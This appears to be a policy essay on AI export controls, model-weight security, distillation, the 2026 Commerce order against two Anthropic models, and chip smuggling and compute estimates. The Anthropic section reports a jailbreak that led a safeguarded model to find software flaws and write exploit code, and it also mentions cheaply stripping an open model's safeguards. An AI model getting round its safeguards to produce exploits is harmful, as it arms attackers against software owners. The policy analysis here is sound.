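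These levels, like RAND's levels for weights, rest on expert judgement. Twenty experts in AI and security contributed, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They largely agreed on the lower levels and on the danger from insiders, but disagreed about measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought these measures essential against foreign states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money.

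Dividing knowledge into compartments limits what any one spy or careless employee can reveal. It also hurts research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. When employees leave, it protects only future work from them. A company can take back a departing engineer's laptop, but the engineer will remember which experiments failed and why. A rival that hires the engineer gets, without copying any files, the kind of long, active teaching that the Bucy task force thought most effective.

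Cold War export officials faced the same difficulty with academic exchanges, but the researchers involved are more important to AI. Chan told Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at some leading AI conferences in 2022. An American company that refused to hire them would lose a large part of the available talent, and some of these researchers would presumably join its rivals.

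Insights could also help a rival get around a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of improvements would reduce the compute needed to about 35 percent of its earlier level (0.5 to the power of 12/8). A rival that obtained a year's improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the chips it would otherwise have needed. It would still need enough good engineers and data to apply the improvements.

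DeepSeek shows how hard it is to separate stolen methods, distillation and original work. Its reported training cost of $5.6 million led many people to think it had found far cheaper methods. The September advisory called the figure misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek itself had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and that outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. They also credit DeepSeek with real algorithmic improvements, though they count distillation among the techniques behind its success.

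### Near-frontier models that anyone can download

Chinese companies often publish the weights of their best models. In *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), an analyst at a US congressional commission on China counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Open release wins users and encourages outsiders to improve the models, which attracts more users.

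Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how close such models have come to the frontier. SCSP scores it 158 on an index that combines more than 50 tests, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The three American agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, Moonshot copied some of Claude Fable 5's abilities into a model that Anthropic doesn't control, even though Anthropic kept its weights secret. Other developers can then distil Kimi K3 on their own computers, where no one can stop them by closing an account.

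Secrecy can therefore protect only the abilities that no open-weight model yet has. Publication changes little for the Chinese government, which could presumably get the model from Moonshot anyway. It matters more for states and criminals that could never have trained such a model. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

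Withholding a model from customers prevents them from distilling it, but other developers may soon match its abilities anyway. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the committees, an American AI developer reported that a new open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The US government's standards institute called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. The committees estimated that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars of compute.

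CoCom had a similar problem with computers made in Taiwan and South Korea, but its members could at least pressure those countries' governments. The United States has much less influence over what Chinese companies publish. Collecting published material was also less useful during the Cold War, because engineers who read a published paper still had to build the machine, whereas a published model is ready to run.

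Chinese companies might stop publishing their best models. The House committees found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If publication stopped, later models would spread to other countries more slowly, but China's own progress would not slow, and models already downloaded would still work.

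## Export licences for AI models

A company that guards its weights well may still want to run its model in a foreign data centre or sell access to foreign customers. Governments can restrict both by requiring an export licence, as CoCom's members did for machines and computers. The United States wrote a licensing rule for weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 it restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter instead, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

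### How export law reaches something nobody ships

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses American exports of dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations also cover technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing controlled drawings to a factory abroad is an export, and giving them to a foreign colleague in California is a "deemed export" to that colleague's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign, wherever they were born.

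A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has usually taken this to mean handing over something that embodies the technology. In 2016 BIS wrote that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. Letting a foreign employee work directly with a weight file is probably a release, but a customer who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights.

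In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

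A model's answers can contain controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under the separate American controls on defence technology. The testers didn't check the answers by building anything. If an answer is controlled, the exporter is probably the company that runs the model, even if the user tricked the model into giving it. But experts can take hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about.

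| What happens | Position under American export law |
|---|---|
| A company sends controlled weights abroad | An export |
| A foreign employee in the United States works with controlled weights | Probably a deemed export |
| A model gives a foreign user controlled technical information | Arguably an export of that information |
| A foreign user gets ordinary answers from a model | Not an export under BIS's earlier opinions, but the June 2026 order treated access as one |

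### The 2025 control on closed weights

In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also added model weights to the American control list under a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would need a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would refuse by default. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes an exemption from licensing for the most trusted group of countries.

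A limit of 10²⁶ training operations is easy to apply because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. But better training methods would soon make the limit a poor guide to ability. If methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023, halving the compute needed every eight months, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model two years later with an eighth of the operations and stay well under the limit. CoCom's limits on computers had the opposite problem, because they covered more ordinary machines as computers improved.

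The rule exempted published weights, and publishing a model could also raise the compute limit below which closed weights were exempt. According to the National Law Review, 4E091 did not control a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a developer anywhere published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company could freely export closed weights trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The rule therefore did not require a licence for models that a rival could roughly match by downloading a published one, though a closed model trained with less compute might still be better. It also meant that a Chinese company could loosen the American control by publishing a large enough model.

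Two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although many people had treated it as dead. BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore no longer has a control class written for AI weights.

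The November rule also restricts chip sales to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This lets BIS limit remote use of the chips by controlling their sale, without treating the use itself as an export.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it, for cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

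On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export" of either model, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those Anthropic employed, and carried criminal and civil penalties.

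The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public rulemaking. BIS had previously used such notices to block chip sales to China. Lutnick cited two powers:

- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
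- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

News reports differ on the reason Lutnick gave for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis beyond the laws he cited. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), also working from a copy of the letter, reported that he named the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports can be true if he named the risk without giving evidence for it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter had no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

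Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and the order left it no time to build a system that could. It therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans whose access the order didn't restrict.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of the order's total cost. Businesses and programmers lost a model they had just begun to use. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the model had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on Europe, wrote that the order had hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans.

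### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, including foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for the project's other partners, including foreign ones.

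Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did and promised in return. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more programming requests that are harmless, and these go to an older model instead. Anthropic promised the government earlier pre-release access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research.

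### Whether the order was justified

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) recounts the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global 2026). He said he had not consulted the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and was not required to.

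Anthropic answered that the technique had revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit the one flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

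Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, and the government has not published an assessment to compare them with. Officials also had a reason for caution beyond the particular flaws Amazon found. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

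But the order didn't fit that concern. An American criminal could have used a jailbreak as well as a foreign one, and Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. If the concern was Chinese and Russian intelligence, the order didn't need to cover Canadians. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave some factual basis for the intelligence risk but found no precedent for using that risk to justify a worldwide requirement. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

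Some critics suspected that the June order was a vendetta against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though the restriction was formally voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before a release.

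The legal case for treating access as an export is weak. Commerce could argue that access releases the technology because a foreign laboratory can use distillation to extract a model's abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Legion sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later, before the dispute over Commerce's authority was settled.

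### Whether licences can slow the spread of AI

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading by denying others access. They say Chinese models moved closer to American ones during three years of chip controls, and that the controls may have pushed China to build cheaper systems and give them away. Cutting off a service without warning also shows foreign governments and companies that relying on American AI is risky, and the obvious alternatives are often Chinese models that anyone can download.

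Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They describe the Chinese company Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the order as a response to it, but a developer can't train a frontier model overnight, so at most Z.ai changed the timing or the advertising. They also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. That growth shows that many users want cheap, adaptable models, but not that those models are as capable as the best American ones.

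Graylin and Rosenwasser also overstate the effect on American laboratories. They conclude that the order locked most engineers at the leading laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff there are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them. The order could still have kept out some of the people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

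A narrowing gap doesn't prove that controls had no effect, since it might have narrowed faster without them. Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing about trust. An 18-day interruption could delay a foreign intelligence service by 18 days at most, while a company that had lost access once might use another supplier for years. A licence requirement for sending weights abroad would damage trust much less, because customers could keep using the model on servers in the United States.

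### Encryption software in the 1990s

The nearest precedent is the American attempt to control exports of encryption software. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program.

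American companies could easily get permission to export encryption only if it was weak, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student found the key to a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using idle time on his institution's computers. Foreign companies sold stronger products, and American ones complained of losing business. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's lists in 1996, and in January 2000 Commerce lifted most of the restrictions on retail products and on published source code.

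In 2026, officials again had to sort internet users by nationality, and they were again restricting American products while foreigners could get similar ones elsewhere. If Anthropic was right that Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, the order withheld very little from anyone who could use that model.

The comparison with encryption fails in important ways for closed weights. Encryption code was short enough to print, and its mathematics was already public, so a competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent program. Nobody can reproduce a frontier model's weights from a published description. Printing a one-terabyte file at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page would take nearly 700 million pages. Encryption also ran on an ordinary computer, whereas running a frontier model takes a great deal of compute.

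The June order was also much easier to enforce. Officials could not take back copies of PGP once people had them, but Anthropic could switch off its models within hours because they ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. The encryption precedent is therefore a good guide to what happens after someone publishes or leaks weights, but a poor one for models that a company keeps to itself.

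### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but would still let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's letter did not make this distinction.

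The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, much as the American rule exempted published weights. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. This licensing requirement could let Beijing hold back a model before its developer publishes it. However, the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

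## Controls on AI chips and computing power

Governments can license chip exports more easily than access to a model, because chips are physical goods that cross borders. Chip controls also limit what a rival can do with any weights it steals or downloads. Their closest Cold War parallel is the West's refusal to sell supercomputers to the Soviet Union.

### Why supercomputers were easier to deny than VAXes

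In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had about 10 percent as much general-purpose computing power as the United States and about 1 percent as much scientific computing power. A single Western supercomputer would have increased the Soviet scientific total by 10 to 100 percent. Each of the seven VAX computers that Richard Mueller tried to smuggle in 1983 would have added about 0.01 percent. But a VAX's value didn't depend only on its computing power, since Soviet engineers could have used even one to design chips.

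The few companies that made supercomputers could keep track of them, but ordinary businesses bought VAXes in large numbers, and an order for a few more attracted little notice. A smuggler would have needed to deliver at least 1,000 VAXes to replace one supercomputer. Even then, the buyer would have struggled to make them work together on one large calculation.

The Soviet Union went without supercomputers for a long time. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) predicted that it would have none before 1985, nine years after an American company delivered the first commercial one. The American lead was four to six years in microprocessors, three to five in memory chips and about a decade in magnetic disks. The gaps were widest where American controls were tightest, since the 1974 limits had withheld the fastest computers and the know-how for the hardest parts of a disk unit.

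That is suggestive, but these products were also among the hardest to make. The reasons the CIA listed for the lag were nearly all domestic, including production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality and secrecy that kept engineers from learning about each other's work. The agency thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority projects and that everyone else would face shortages.

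### The rules in December 2026

In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports of all advanced AI chips to China, and it has since extended the controls to what is needed to make or rent them.

| Layer | American rule |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Exports to China need a licence. Officials consider Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, but the most advanced chips are off limits. |
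| High-bandwidth memory | Exports to China have needed a licence since December 2024. |
| Chipmaking tools | Advanced tools need a licence, including some that foreign companies make with American technology. |
| Chips made to order | Chip factories must presume that an advanced design is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. |
| Rented computing | Chips need a licence if they are going to a data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. |
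| Countries with a high risk of diversion | Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless the user is an American company. |

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. An AI chip without enough of it is idle much of the time. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, BIS restricted this memory in the same rule that added new controls on chipmaking equipment. The rule also extended American controls to more exports by foreign companies, the kind of claim that CoCom's members resented.

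Today's allies have cooperated on some controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how American officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML from maintaining equipment at Chinese factories. But the Senate is considering a bill to compel allies to match American restrictions, which suggests that voluntary cooperation has left gaps.

Chinese designers can also order chips from a factory abroad. Galeev and Sastry wrote that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may already have made millions of controlled chips for Huawei. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a factory can show that a design isn't a restricted AI chip.

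### The reversals over the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with US export limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025. The administration allowed sales to resume three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then, smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to the Financial Times. After sales resumed, Beijing restricted H20 imports.

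Much the same happened with the more powerful H200. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the chip and began judging each application separately, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had arranged for the chips to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But in July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

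China was also holding up the trade. In August it began admitting a limited number of H200s. The United States allowed each Chinese buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips.

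Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, the quarter's sales would be about 80,000 chips.

These reversals were another case of "light switch" diplomacy. They also gave smugglers business, because a Chinese company that can't rely on next month's legal supply has good reason to stay in touch with a grey-market dealer.

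### Rented computing

A Chinese company can use an American chip without importing it. For example, it can send data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. American rules generally permitted this until November 2026, even for chips they barred from export to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and data centres already serving them have 90 days from 19 November to get one. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

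Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across data centres that work as one. Total processing performance is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model in a useful time.

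Data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This will catch a well-known Chinese company renting under its own name, but a front company can rent computing power as easily as Bruchhausen's companies bought equipment, and it doesn't need a warehouse. Chinese companies could also split their work across unconnected data centres and stay under the threshold at each, although that would make it harder to train one large model.

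The rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies reported in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kress expected demand for newer chips to make up for any loss. As in the 1980s, much of the cost would come from lost trade with friendly countries.

### How much computing power China has

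Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5 percent to 12.5 percent, mostly because they count different things. They usually convert all chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| What the estimate includes | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5 percent |
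| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10 percent |
| Chips in China and rented abroad, including smuggled ones | About an eighth |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The middle one comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and is based on customs records. The highest comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

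Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed smuggling estimate, concludes that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One started with known cases and allegations, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell.

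The two methods gave similar medians, 530,000 and 700,000, but each depends on a guess. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and investigators had noticed about a quarter of the chips leaving legitimate supply chains, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect as those crimes. Two other published estimates add little confirmation. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk's estimate also builds on CNAS.

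Trade records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference could have other causes, such as misclassified goods, but it is about what large-scale smuggling would produce.

Direct estimates of rented capacity are scarcer. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of the computing power inside China, the total there is about 2 million. Subtracting that from ChinaTalk's 2.8 million leaves about 800,000 that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both totals are so uncertain that the real number could easily be half or twice that, but the estimate suggests that renting had become about as important as smuggling before the November rule.

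### The CIA's calculation repeated for AI chips

The CIA's method of comparing one machine with the national total also works for smuggled AI chips. The table shows how much another batch of each size would add to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The Megaspeed and Supermicro figures are allegations.

| Batch | H100-equivalents | Increase in China's total |
|---|---|---|
| An order that one dealer called typical | 300 | 0.01 percent |
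| Chips in the Hao Global case | 1,776 | 0.06 percent |
| Chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres | 111,000 | 4 percent |
| Chips in the Supermicro case | 141,000 | 5 percent |
| All publicly alleged cases through 2025 | 282,000 | 10 percent |

No single smuggled shipment can change China's position as much as one supercomputer could have changed the Soviet Union's. A typical grey-market order increases China's total computing power by about the same percentage as one VAX computer would have increased the Soviet Union's scientific computing power. All the known cases together barely match the CIA's lowest estimate of the percentage increase from one supercomputer.

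AI chips are as easy to smuggle as small computers, but they work together in a way that VAXes did not. A company with enough fast networking equipment can combine hundreds of small orders into a cluster as useful as a supercomputer and train a large model on it. Officials faced an early version of this problem in the 1990s, when, according to CEPA, buyers got around limits on powerful computers by combining weaker chips.

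### What growth does to a fixed supply

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if a buyer purchases the same amount of computing power each year, its share of sales will fall to 40 percent of its original level after one year (1 ÷ 2.5) and 16 percent after two (1 ÷ 2.5²).

The buyer's share of all chips in use falls more slowly because it still has the chips it bought before. The last column assumes that sales had already been growing at the same rate for years, that the buyer had kept pace until then, and that old chips keep working.

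| Years of flat purchases | Share of new sales, compared with the start | Share of all chips, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 1 | 40 percent | 64 percent |
| 2 | 16 percent | 35 percent |
| 3 | 6 percent | 18 percent |

Growth in the world chip market helps the side with access to new chips even if enforcement doesn't improve. But smuggling grew faster than the market from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. Most of the increase in computing power came from smugglers switching to newer, more powerful chips, so counting chips alone would have understated it.

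China's ability can also grow while its share of computing power shrinks, because it still adds chips every year and better training methods let it do more with each one. Relative computing power matters most if the goal is to stay ahead of China. A danger such as hacking depends more on whether China has enough chips to build and run a capable model, however many the United States has.

### Whether denial builds a Chinese chip industry

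The main objection to chip controls is that they give China's own manufacturers a protected market. James Lewis of CEPA argues that American restrictions created foreign competitors in earlier cases. When the United States blocked satellite exports, Europe subsidised its own component makers, which advertised products free of American controls. After the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built a successful drone industry. Lewis thinks limits on computer exports in the 1990s encouraged China to invest in chips.

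These cases show that denying a buyer technology can give it more reason to build its own. But Lewis says much less about cases where controls worked, mentioning only "a few successes" such as designs for parts of military jet engines. Turkey could also turn to other suppliers for most of what a drone maker needed, whereas the United States and its allies control many of the tools for making advanced chips.

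Huawei's output remains small. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its Ascend 950 chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put the share at 4 percent, using very generous assumptions about Huawei's production, and projected a fall to 2 percent in 2027. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the whole United States. None of these figures includes every Chinese manufacturer, and several of the people who produced or cited them favour tighter controls.

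Memory is Huawei's worst bottleneck. If it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's computing output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with inputs at a plant in Yerevan that made a type of computer memory. A Japanese firm handed over the complete plant in December 1976. It could produce 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals.

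Unlike the Yerevan plant, Huawei has demanding customers, and its suppliers learn to waste fewer chips with every extra batch. Still, selling China more American chips might do little to weaken its efforts to make its own. Beijing limited imports of the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to allow them, so it evidently wants its own industry whatever the United States does. For now, restrictions on tools and memory seem to hold back Chinese production more than the protected market helps it.

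### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

The alleged smuggling schemes are much larger than their Cold War predecessors. Bruchhausen's companies bought about $10.5 million of equipment in four years. American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent them on to China. The prosecutors have so far specified that $510 million worth reached China in April and May of 2025. According to the indictment, the buyer had nowhere to keep or use so many servers, which a careful seller might have noticed. In the Hao Global case, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

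The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, shows how slowly an investigation can move. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the government's timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, while American agents and Singapore police checked Megaspeed's sites. In November 2026 the Justice Department was still investigating.

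Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, more investigators would not have prevented the delay. BIS later announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule on rented computing, which is unusual for a rule that Commerce has to enforce.

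American agencies also depend on governments that may not share their aims. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips went on to other countries. Dealing in restricted chips is legal inside China, so prosecutors can pursue only the part of the supply chain outside the country.

### Chip registries and location checks

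CoCom often lost track of controlled goods once they left the factory. Galeev and Sastry therefore support a registry to which owners would report each AI chip's serial number, location and any later sale. The idea comes from the researchers Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird, who point out that BIS doesn't know where exported AI chips are. A Senate bill would have Commerce track chips, and CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes draft regulations for a notification requirement.

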